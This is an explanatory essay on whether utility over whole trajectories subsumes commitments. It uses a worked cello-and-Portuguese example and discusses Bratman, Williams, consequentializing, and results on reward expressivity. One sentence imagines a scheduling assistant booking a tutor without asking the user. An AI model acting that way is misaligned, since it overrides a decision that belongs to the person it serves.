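# Whether utility over whole trajectories already subsumes commitments and projects

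## What are commitments, projects and utility over whole trajectories?

A commitment is a promise or settled intention that guides what a person does later and that they do not reconsider every time circumstances change. A project is a long-running aim, such as learning an instrument or restoring a house, that organizes many actions and whose details the person works out along the way. Philosophers of action treat both as basic parts of human agency. Economists and artificial intelligence researchers mostly assign numbers to outcomes or actions instead, and model behaviour as a more or less successful attempt to get high numbers.

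*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual way of scoring behaviour, one step at a time, cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a preference ordering records what someone chose but not why. Defenders of utility functions reply that a utility function can instead score entire histories, from the first action to the last. They say it can then rank the history in which a person keeps the promise above the one in which they break it.

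The reply rests on a formal fact that AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that course of behaviour above every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utilities over long sequences can capture preferences that extend through time. But they object that with no limits on the function's form, an observer can no longer tell a sensible explanation of someone's choices from an absurd one, and many such functions are too hard to maximize or even to compute.

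### Mara's four evenings

An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Mara has four free evenings, and on each she either practises the cello (C) or studies Portuguese (P). She values an evening of either, taken by itself, at 3. She spends the first two on the cello. Then a friend unexpectedly offers her a free Portuguese tutor for the remaining evenings. This raises P to 4 and leaves C at 3, but she stays with the cello.

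| Evenings | Step values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 | 12 |
| CCCP | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| CCPC | 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 | 13 |
| CCPP | 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 14 |

Anyone who predicts from the step values alone expects CCPP, and by Mara's own figures her choice is worth 2 less than that. We don't know why she stays. She may have planned to give all four evenings to the cello, she may dislike tutors, or she may not have realized how good the offer was.

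### Scoring steps and scoring histories

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act from numerical rewards. At each step t the world is in some state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. A trajectory, or history, is the full sequence:

ξ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ)

For Mara n is 4, the state includes whether she has a tutor on offer, and "CCCC" is shorthand for the trajectory she actually followed. A policy is a rule that gives, after every possible history so far, the probability of each next action:

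π(a | hₜ), where hₜ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ)

A policy therefore covers situations that never arise. Mara's includes what she would have done if the tutor had turned up on the first evening. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They use a narrower notion of a policy, one that depends only on the current state, because common learning algorithms work that way. Promise-keeping usually needs the wider notion, because what a person ought to do tonight may depend on what they said last week, and the present state of the world may not record it.

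A Markovian reward is a score R(sₜ, aₜ) for each step that depends on the current situation and action and on nothing earlier. The value of a trajectory is the sum of these scores:

G(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)

When trajectories have no end, Subramani and colleagues multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that later rewards count for less. Mara's example covers only four evenings, so it needs no discount. The 3s and 4s in her table are Markovian rewards.

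A trajectory utility drops the requirement that the score be a sum. It is any function that assigns a real number to each member of Ξ, the set of all trajectories:

U : Ξ → ℝ

Every sum of step rewards is a trajectory utility, but not every trajectory utility is a sum of step rewards. Suppose a week has four evenings, each spent on subject C or subject P, and a utility gives 10 to a week spent wholly on one subject and 0 to any mixed week. Scoring each evening separately by its subject can't reproduce this utility. Evening by evening, CCCC and PPPP together contain the same choices as CCPP and PPCC, so separate scores would give both pairs the same total, but the utility gives 20 to the first pair and 0 to the second. Separate scores can match the utility only if the state includes a record of the earlier evenings, which is the condition that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attach to Markovian rewards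 in general.

The online essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from preferences over its whole history. If Mara cares only about how well she plays and speaks once the four evenings are over, her utility can be a function of the final state alone, but if she cares about having seen something through, it must also depend on the path.

Chance also plays a part, so a policy does not usually fix a single trajectory. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities of the trajectories it might produce, each weighted by its probability:

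EU(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) × U(ξ)

The sum is over all trajectories, and P(ξ | π) is the probability that ξ results when the agent follows π. An agent maximizes expected utility if no available policy has higher expected utility than the one it follows.

### Learning preferences from choices

Preference learning runs this machinery backwards. The learner starts from what people choose, or from which of two options they say is better, and looks for a reward or utility function that would account for it. Economists speak of revealed preferences. In AI the best-known versions are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from a person's conduct, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward model to people's judgements and then trains a system to score well on it. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the learner needs a model of choice with some noise in it, and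 the most common one is the Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes a choice c is proportional to the exponential of β times the expected utility of c, where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

On Mara's step values, this model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^β) that she picks the cello on an evening when she could have the tutor. With β = 1, that is about 27 per cent for one evening and 7 per cent for both. With β = 3, the probability for both evenings is about 0.2 per cent. A learner who holds the step values fixed must attribute her constancy to a lot of noise, while one who is free to adjust them will conclude that she likes the cello better than tutored Portuguese, and neither will infer that she has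 a plan. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that a system aligned to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

### Bratman's account of plans

Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) offers an account of what it would be for Mara to have a plan. Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide each matter as it arises, and he gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, so settling a matter early lets a person act on careful thought at a moment that will leave no room for it. People also have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own other activities. He concludes that an intention for next Sunday is a state of mind in its own right, which philosophers should not try to reduce to a mixture of desire and belief.

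Plans of this sort are partial. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the account into a design for an artificial reasoner. They describe someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but leaves the route and the choice of credit card for later. She must settle these details in time to carry out the plan. If she intends to have the book today but never works out how to get it, her plans suffer from what Bratman calls means-end incoherence.

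A plan also narrows the options its owner considers. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and to meet an old friend that afternoon. The afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he does not weigh it against the cab and the bus, because taking it would mean missing his friend. Bratman calls this a filter of admissibility. He compares only the remaining options for speed, convenience and cost.

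Stability is the part of the account that matters most for Mara. Someone who has formed an intention is disposed not to reconsider it, even, up to a point, when they learn something new. Bratman imagines walking up to a theatre and discovering that he could go to a string quartet concert instead. The philosopher Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on once their view of the situation proves wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Other plans have grown up around the first one, and whoever reconsiders it must trace the consequences through all of them. Sometimes a person would change their mind if they reconsidered, but the gain would be too small to justify the effort. It is then reasonable to act on the old intention, even though someone starting from scratch would have chosen differently.

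Plans can still be revoked. A person who comes to believe that they cannot do what they intended has to reconsider. The 1988 design includes a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it clashes with the plan. An agent whose override is too sensitive would rethink everything, while one whose override is not sensitive enough would keep to its plan despite changes that matter. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, analysed commitment more formally by specifying the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. The idea is still current in AI. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on Bratman in treating an AI agent's behaviour as more agentic when lasting commitments organize it.

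In Mara's case, the tutor plays the role of the string quartet. If she had planned four evenings of cello, the filter would rule out Portuguese, and she would weigh it only if there were an override. By her step values, switching would gain her 2. If rethinking the week and undoing her arrangements would lose her more than that, she is right to carry on. This argument rests only on her own desires.

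The harder case is one in which reconsidering would have led to a better choice. Bratman answers that people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, and failing to reconsider is reasonable if the habit serves the person's desires well enough over the long run. Elijah Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), sets out the obvious objection that a person who refuses to think again when doing so would improve the choice looks like a "plan-worshipper". In the book's essays, Bratman finds a further reason to stick with plans in the importance people attach to governing their own lives.

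Bratman's view only partly supports those who want to set commitments against desires. In his 1992 paper, he assumes that practical rationality is, at bottom, a matter of satisfying rational desires, and a defender of trajectory utility could accept most of what he says about the purpose of plans. The dispute is over whether a description of an agent can leave out the plan, given that the plan helps determine which options the agent ever compares. His account also concerns intentions rather than promises. A promise gives a second person a claim on its being kept and the power to release the promiser, whereas Mara doesn't owe her cello evenings to anyone.

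### Ground projects

The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "ground project" for an undertaking or attachment that gives a person's life much of its meaning. *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* (Scripter, 2024) traces the idea to a distinction between two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive, as when a person who expects to be around tomorrow wants coffee. Others, which Williams called categorical, help to answer the question of whether to go on living at all. Ground projects carry categorical desires. Most people have several connected ground projects, and would have to lose all or most of them for their lives to lose that meaning.

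The word "project" suggests a task with an end point, and the philosopher Susan Wolf has objected that relationships are not much like that. Williams used the word broadly enough to include them. His integrity objection to utilitarianism also relies on the idea of projects. Playing the cello might be a ground project for Mara or a way to fill four evenings, and the record would be CCCC either way.

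### What "subsumes" could mean

The claim that trajectory utility subsumes commitments could mean at least five things, and a good argument for one may not support another.

- Can a trajectory utility reproduce the behaviour? For Mara this takes only a function that ranks CCCC above the other weeks open to her.
- Can it explain the behaviour? A high score for CCCC fits a plan, a dislike of tutors and plain inattention equally well, and an explanation has to say which of them kept her at the cello.
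- Can anyone learn it? An observer who has seen four evenings must find the right function among all those that fit what she did.
- Can it predict what she will do in a new situation? Suppose the tutor had turned up before the first evening. If Mara stayed with the cello only because she had a plan under way, she would have had nothing to stick to at that point, and her step values favour Portuguese. If she simply prefers the cello to tutored Portuguese, she would have chosen the cello anyway.
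- Does an assistant that relies on it respect her? A scheduling program might calculate that CCPP is the better week and book the tutor without asking. Even if the program had her utility exactly right, Mara could reasonably object that the decision was hers to make.

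## How can keeping a commitment be written as maximizing utility?

A proof in three steps shows why some trajectory utility will always rank a person's conduct first. It covers any deterministic policy, meaning one that names exactly one action after each history so far. (Deliberate randomizing is another matter, because no expected utility can make tossing a coin strictly better than both of the options it chooses between.)

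### The indicator utility

Call the policy π, and let π(hₜ) stand for the action it names after the history hₜ. The indicator utility for π scores trajectories like this:

Uπ(ξ) = 1 if aₜ = π(hₜ) at every step t, and Uπ(ξ) = 0 otherwise

1. Suppose an agent follows π. Chance may still decide which states come up, but at every step the agent takes the action that π names. Every trajectory it can produce therefore scores 1, so EU(π) = 1.
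2. No trajectory scores more than 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1.
3. Hence no policy beats π. For a rival policy ρ, EU(ρ) is the probability that an agent following ρ never departs from π, and that falls below 1 as soon as ρ has any chance of departing.

The proof assumes only that π is deterministic, so it applies to promises. Suppose someone promises on Monday to help a friend move on Saturday. A sensible policy is to turn up unless they fall ill or the friend releases them from the promise. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can include both conditions. The indicator utility gives 1 to the history in which the friend still wants help and the promiser spends Saturday carrying boxes. It also gives 1 to the history in which the friend hires movers and says not to come, and the promiser stays at home.

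The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the best-known statement of the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), and notes that others had found it before him. Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) used the all-or-nothing version to show that any agent can be rewritten as a utility maximizer. Shah instead gives each action 1 point if the policy π would take it after the history so far and 0 if not, then adds up the points. Over n steps, π scores n points, and any agent that departs from it scores fewer.

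The two versions differ in how they score behaviour after a lapse. Suppose π is the policy of practising every evening, and someone skips Tuesday. The all-or-nothing version now scores the week 0 whatever they do, so it gives them no reason to practise on Wednesday. Shah's version still adds a point for each further evening of practice, so maximizing it also reproduces how the policy would have them recover. However, Shah's version needs trajectories of equal length, or a discount if they never end. Otherwise an agent might gain by departing from π once to prolong the trajectory and collect more points.

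Shah warned that, because the construction fits every policy, we cannot tell whether an agent has goals just from knowing that it maximizes some expected utility. Defenders of trajectory utility can accept both this point and the theorem.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

The indicator utility for what Mara did assigns 1 to the history in which the tutor became available after the second evening and she played the cello on all four evenings, and 0 to every other history. CCCC therefore ranks highest, and the three weeks she did not choose tie at 0.

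A second rewriting keeps Mara's step values and changes the description of what she is choosing. The defender says that a Portuguese lesson taken after abandoning the cello is a different outcome from a Portuguese lesson by itself, and that her 4 was the value of the lesson by itself. If a lesson that involves abandoning the cello is worth only 2 to her, CCPP comes to 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, and she does better to stay with the cello. Any value below 3 would give the same result.

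This is less of a trick than it may seem. Mamou (2018) points out in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard versions of decision theory, required descriptions to include everything relevant to the person deciding. So if Mara minds dropping things halfway, the description should include whether she does so.

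The difficulty is knowing when to stop, and the philosopher John Broome gave the problem its standard form in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example, as Mamou retells it, is a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences run in a circle, which breaks the rule that preferences must be transitive (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C). But Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when the alternative was Rome would not. Once "home" is split into two outcomes, his ranking is a straight line:

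home when offered Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when offered mountaineering

Broome worries that anyone can redescribe outcomes to make any set of choices consistent, and then transitivity no longer rules anything out. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives a similar example, in which a diner keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, repeatedly returning to ones he has already traded away. He seems to be wasting money, unless he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

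Broome offers two remedies. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people split outcomes as they please but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless they have a good reason not to be. Either way, somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that anyone who thinks reason can demand only consistency among a person's preferences can therefore use neither remedy. The same is true of a defender who wants trajectory utility to stay neutral about what is worth wanting. The defender has to know something about Mara's reasons to say that "after abandoning the cello" marks a real difference for her while "on a Thursday" does not.

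James Dreier, another philosopher, proposed a test that leaves the judgement to Maurice. Maurice is asked whether he would prefer "home when offered Rome" to mountaineering, a choice he could never actually face. If he would, he cares about the relation between his options, and his circular preferences are harmless. Mamou objects that someone can have a good reason for such preferences and still fail the test, because the reason may lie in a different pair of options. A woman might love skiing and love Rome, yet be homesick in Rome whenever she knows she could have stayed at home. Her feeling concerns Rome and home, so a question about mountaineering would not reveal it. The equivalent question for Mara is whether she would take the tutor if it did not mean dropping the cello. Her answer would be useful evidence, but an observer could not infer it from four evenings of practice.

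### A cost for switching

The third rewriting leaves the outcomes alone and adds one term. Mara pays 5 each time she changes subject from one evening to the next:

U(ξ) = sum of step values − 5 × number of switches

| Week | Indicator utility | Finer outcomes | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCC | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| CCCP | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| CCPC | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| CCPP | 0 | 10 | 9 |

All three functions rank CCCC first. The switching cost is by far the simplest, since it needs only one number for any number of evenings. If the state records what Mara did the evening before, the function becomes a sum of Markovian rewards again, which ordinary planning algorithms can maximize. Her behaviour doesn't show that the number is 5, since any number above 2 would have kept her at the cello.

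It is also a rather crude model of a commitment. Had Mara planned to alternate the two subjects, CPCP, the same term would subtract 15 for doing exactly what she had planned. A better term would penalize departures from the plan, but then the state has to record the plan, and the defender has put a representation of it into the model after all.

### What the three rewritings predict

If the friend's offer had come before the first evening, Mara could have had the tutor all week. With the penalty for switching, PPPP scores 16 because it involves no switch, CCCC scores 12, and every mixed week scores less than 16. We would therefore predict that she chooses Portuguese every evening.

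The indicator utility gives no prediction. Like the function that AI Impacts describes, it assigns 1 only to the history that actually occurred, in which the tutor arrived after the second evening. No history in the new situation matches that one, so every week open to Mara scores 0. An observer could have given 1 to any week of four cello evenings, with or without a tutor, and would then predict the cello. But the observer would be guessing which features of the week mattered, because the construction does not specify them. Shah's version does cover the new situation, because it starts from a complete policy, but to write that policy down the observer must already know what Mara would do if the tutor came first.

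The prediction from the finer outcomes depends on which lessons the defender gives the lower value. If these are lessons that involve abandoning the cello, Mara has abandoned nothing on the first evening, so the old value of 4 applies and she chooses Portuguese, 16 to 12. If they are instead tutored lessons taken when she could have been playing the cello, PPPP is worth 8 and she plays the cello. Both descriptions fit the four evenings equally well.

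Even on the first of these descriptions, the finer outcomes and the switching cost soon lead to different choices. Suppose Mara weakens and accepts the tutor on the third evening. Under the switching cost, she stays with Portuguese on the fourth, since going back to the cello would lose her another 5. Under the finer outcomes, she goes back to the cello, because a further lesson would still be worth only 2. The choices also differ if she has ten free evenings instead of four, with the tutor available for the last eight. She then accepts the tutor under the switching cost, since eight better evenings outweigh a single loss of 5, but refuses under the finer outcomes, since she would lose on every lesson.

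| New situation | Indicator utility for the observed history | Finer outcomes ("after abandoning the cello") | Switching cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor available from the first evening | No prediction | Portuguese, 16 to 12 | Portuguese, 16 to 12 |
| Fourth evening, after she accepts the tutor on the third | No prediction | Cello, 3 to 2 | Portuguese, 4 to −2 |
| Eight evenings left when the tutor arrives | No prediction | Cello, 24 to 16 | Portuguese, 27 to 24 |

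So at least three utility functions reproduce her behaviour but imply different predictions about what she will do next. A person who drops the cello when eight evenings remain has a quite different attitude to what she has started from a person who never drops it.

### Duties rewritten as goals

Moral philosophers call the same move "consequentializing". Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Ordinary morality seems to disagree, since most people think they should keep some promises even when breaking them would do a little more good. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, proposed removing the disagreement by counting whatever matters in a duty-based theory among the consequences, so that a broken promise is itself a bad result. "Consequence" then has to cover more than what an act causes. *Going Algorithmic*,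 a book chapter on such methods, cites Dreier's later example of someone practising her badminton serve, who may value the fitness it brings but may also value the practising as part of a good life. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for every plausible theory. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines the task as finding, for a moral theory M, a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the best outcome permits and forbids exactly the acts that M does.

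Counting broken promises as bad is not enough to capture a commitment to keeping one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If broken promises are simply bad, one is better than two and Abe should break his, but most people disagree. The usual repair is to give each agent a separate ranking, in which Abe's own promises count for more. Trajectory utility already includes this repair, because Mara's function ranks histories for Mara alone. Some theories may still be impossible to rewrite this way, such as those that allow choices in which every option is wrong, and *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* argues that this is true even of standard Kantian and Aristotelian ethics. Brown also questions what a successful rewriting would show. If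 you hire someone to paint your red house blue and they build a blue replica next door, your house is still red. A consequentialist twin of M may likewise be a different theory that agrees with M about every act. Brown suggests that the consequentializer can avoid this problem by letting "the good" name whatever ought to be maximized. "Utility" can likewise name whatever Mara's conduct maximizes, but then it no longer explains why she stayed.

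### What defenders gain

Some philosophers consequentialize for purely practical reasons, and defenders of trajectory utility have much the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Seth Lazar, who rewrites his duty-based moral theory in consequentialist form so that he can apply decision theory to it. The first benefit is that a promise, a habit, a liking for someone's company and the price of a taxi can all enter one function, without a special rule for each pair that might conflict.

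The trade-off can then be calculated. With a switching cost of 5 and two evenings left, staying with the cello is worth 6, and switching to lessons worth v each is worth 2v − 5. Mara should therefore switch if v is above 5.5. She would turn down a tutor whose lessons are worth 4 each, but accept an exceptional one whose lessons are worth 6. Bratman's planner also gives up a plan when the alternative is good enough, through the filter override, but Bratman doesn't specify the threshold.

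The second benefit concerns risk. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar observes that philosophers who believe in duties have been slow to say what people should do under uncertainty, no doubt because the standard tools look so much like consequentialist reasoning. He thinks the basic tenets of decision theory should not deter them. One of the standard tools is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. As Shah notes, the outcomes can be whole histories, so the theorem does not exclude a person who cares about finishing what they start.

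Suppose the friend knows a tutor whose lessons would be worth 7 each to Mara, but who may turn out to be busy on both evenings. Mara has to decide now, and if the tutor is busy she will study alone, which is worth 3 an evening. Let p be the probability that the tutor is free. Switching is worth

14p + 6(1 − p) − 5 = 8p + 1

and staying is worth 6, so she should switch if p is greater than 5/8. A bare resolution to stick with the cello gives no answer to this question until someone says how strong the resolution is.

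*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), by Colyvan, Cox and Steele, argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of duty-based ethics, but that other versions fit less easily, and that a model that gets the right verdicts may still misrepresent the motives behind them. The general proof also doesn't supply thresholds like Mara's 5.5 and 5/8, which come from the switching cost that someone had to think of and put a number on. It guarantees only the indicator utility, which gives 0 to every week with a better or a less reliable tutor, so it can't show how good or how certain an offer would have to be before she took it.

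## What can a utility function over trajectories not express?

Suppose someone who promised to help a friend move decides on Saturday to go to the beach instead. He can phone to say so, which gives the friend a chance to find other help, or he can not turn up. Phoning is plainly better, but the all-or-nothing indicator utility gives both histories 0.

Making one policy optimal is easy, but it does not ensure that all policies are ranked correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that even a Markovian reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. They ask for a full ranking because a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward has to guide it among the others. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the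 example of an agent on a grid with a goal and a fire. Knowing that it is best to reach the goal quickly does not tell us whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start forever.

A utility function over trajectories can also rank failures, for instance by assigning 10 to helping, 4 to phoning and 0 to silence. It fails only on more awkward rankings, whereas Markovian reward fails on much simpler ones.

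### Why a step-by-step reward loses the promise

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. They add a fifth axiom, about time, to the four of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Preferences over histories satisfy all five only if they fit a utility of this form:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is a first step, h is whatever follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Let H be a Saturday spent helping and B a Saturday at the beach. Then

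u(t · H) − u(t · B) = γ(t) × [u(H) − u(B)]

What happens on Monday can reduce how strongly a person prefers the beach to helping, but it can't reverse that preference. If he prefers the beach after a Monday of small talk, he cannot prefer helping after a Monday on which he promised to help.

The defender replies, as with Mara's evenings, that the state should record what came before, so that a day at the beach with a promise outstanding can have a lower reward than an ordinary one. Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe, in which the reward for a step is whatever the step adds to the utility of the history so far:

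r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

When the rewards are summed over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split any score for a complete sequence into scores for its steps, provided the state records the entire sequence so far.

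A reward that depends on the whole history can require an enormous amount of memory. Thirty evenings with two subjects to choose from make more than a billion possible histories, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. Tracking a promise takes much less memory, perhaps only the entry "owes help on Saturday", which is the kind of entry reward machines store.

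Another of Abel and colleagues' examples looks much like a commitment. An agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep to it. No Markovian reward that depends only on the agent's position makes the four acceptable policies better than all others, for the same reason that evening-by-evening scores cannot rank both an all-cello week and an all-Portuguese week above mixed ones. A trajectory utility can do this by giving 1 only to histories with no change of direction.

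Abel and colleagues also checked how common such failures are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and tested whether any Markovian reward could make exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary promises lead to them, because random sets of policies are not much like the things people commit themselves to.

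### Comparing seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison, covering 17 ways of stating an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines, temporal logic formulas (such as "eventually A and eventually B") and trajectory utilities. One can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for every pair, in both directions.

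A utility function over trajectories can produce any ranking that Markovian rewards, long-run average rewards, temporal logic or reward machines can. But it can produce no more rankings than a sum of discounted rewards passed through an arbitrary function before averaging. The proof chooses the rewards so that no two trajectories have the same total. Each total then identifies one trajectory, and the arbitrary function can assign it any score. Subramani and colleagues admit that a real computer could not rely on this construction, because it stores numbers with finite precision.

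They conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Unrestricted trajectory utilities are generally intractable. They prove which rankings each formalism can and cannot produce, but their claim about optimization is a judgement, since they did not measure how hard each formalism is to use. Allowing policies that use the agent's history, which their definition excludes, would not remove any formalism's failures, because a formalism that cannot produce a ranking of the narrower set of policies cannot produce it within the larger set either.

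### Expected utility is linear in probabilities

The rankings that trajectory utility misses mostly involve probabilities. An agent that randomizes as it goes could instead settle every conditional choice by lottery before it starts. It would then be drawing one deterministic policy πᵢ from a list, with some probability wᵢ, and following it to the end. In a problem with finitely many steps and actions, the list is finite and

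EU(π) = w₁ × EU(π₁) + w₂ × EU(π₂) + … + wₖ × EU(πₖ)

A randomized policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those deterministic policies does at least as well, and the agent never strictly needs to randomize.

This holds only if the agent can use its history. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to two evenings that contain one cello session and one Portuguese lesson, in either order, and 0 to anything else. Someone who can't remember the first evening or tell the two evenings apart will do the same thing on both if she follows a fixed rule, so she scores 0. If she tosses a coin each evening, her expected score is ½. If she can remember the first evening, she can choose the other activity on the second and score 1.

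Suppose Tom assures a friend that there is at least an even chance he'll come to her concert. He prefers certainly going to certainly staying away, but any chance of going that is at least even keeps his word, and he is indifferent among those chances. Let a be the utility of going and b the utility of staying away. The first preference requires a > b. Indifference between certainly going and an even chance of going requires a = ½a + ½b, and so a = b. Subramani and colleagues use this contradiction to show that trajectory utility cannot express a bare probability threshold.

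A similar problem affects promises about averages. Suppose a courier has promised that her expected arrival time will be no later than the agreed time, and otherwise wants to earn as much as she can.

| Option | Extra pay | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | On time |
| B | 5 | One hour late |
| C | 0 | One hour early |

She prefers A to B, because B breaks the promise. But if she must choose between a coin toss between A and C and a coin toss between B and C, she prefers the second. The first has an expected extra pay of 0.5 and an expected arrival half an hour early, while the second has an expected extra pay of 2.5 and an expected arrival exactly on time. Expected utility forbids this reversal, because adding the same half-chance of C to both sides cannot change which is larger. This is the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with constraints on averages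 can violate it. Separate rewards with a minimum for each would help, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, but the agent is then no longer maximizing the expected value of a single utility.

Some people say they would never trade a promise for pleasure. If keeping a promise is worth 1,000,000 and an enjoyable evening is worth 10, maximizing expected utility favors the promise when the evening would certainly break it. But if the evening adds only a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the promise, the expected loss is 1, so the evening is favored. Whatever finite value we give the promise, a small enough risk of breaking it will be acceptable. Absolute priority would rule out even that risk, which requires a ranking in which pleasures only break ties between options that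 are equal with respect to promises. Subramani and colleagues show that in some environments no assignment of single numbers to policies, let alone to trajectories, can reproduce such a ranking.

The defender can answer each of these cases. Most people would leave the house even though an accident might make them miss an appointment, so they probably don't hold the absolute priority. If the courier makes a hundred deliveries, her actual average is a feature of the history, and her utility can depend on it. Tom may care whether he spoke honestly, and a history can include that. Subramani and colleagues also take a more general answer seriously. If preferences among policies depend only on the probabilities of trajectories, and only finitely many trajectories are possible, then any ranking that trajectory utility cannot express must violate either independence or continuity, the axiom that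 rules out absolute priorities. They wonder how much we would gain by going beyond trajectory utility if we ought to accept those axioms.

Whether we ought to satisfy independence is disputed. The usual argument for separability, the family of requirements that includes independence, is that people who violate it end up worse off by their own standards in some sequences of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that this doesn't show that they are irrational if they value uncertain prospects in their own right, as well as the outcomes those prospects may lead to.

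### The parent who promised to toss a coin

A parent has one treat and two children, Robbie and Bobbie, and has promised to toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think tossing the coin is better than just giving the treat to either child. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson use this example, based on one by the economist Peter Diamond, to examine whether a preference for fair chances is rational.

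| What happens | Utility if histories record only who got the treat | Utility if they also record the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie gets it without a toss | 1 | 1 |
| Bobbie gets it without a toss | 1 | 1 |
| Heads, and Robbie gets it | 1 | 1.2 |
| Tails, and Bobbie gets it | 1 | 1.2 |
| The parent ignores the result | 1 | 0 |

If only the recipient counts, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as handing over the treat directly. Unequal values would not make the toss the best option either. If Robbie's having the treat were worth 1 and Bobbie's 0.8, the toss would be worth 0.9, less than giving it to Robbie. Once histories include the toss, tossing and obeying the coin is worth 1.2, more than either alternative. Linearity still holds, because tossing is now an action with its own consequences, and the parent chooses it deterministically.

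The record of the toss also matters afterwards. If the parent valued a fair chance and looked only at what could still happen, she would want to toss again after the coin landed heads, and again after that. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a "resolute" agent, who would instead carry out the plan she made at the start. A trajectory utility can produce the same conduct by giving a low score to histories with a second toss, which makes the first result binding.

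There is some evidence that people care about chances they no longer have. In the lab experiment in *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, subjects most often chose the option with fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to the option with a fair outcome afterwards. If they had expected to switch and saw it as a lapse, they should have wanted to bind themselves in advance. Tests of whether they wanted to do so strongly supported a different explanation, that they were consistent over time but did not judge a choice by its future consequences alone.

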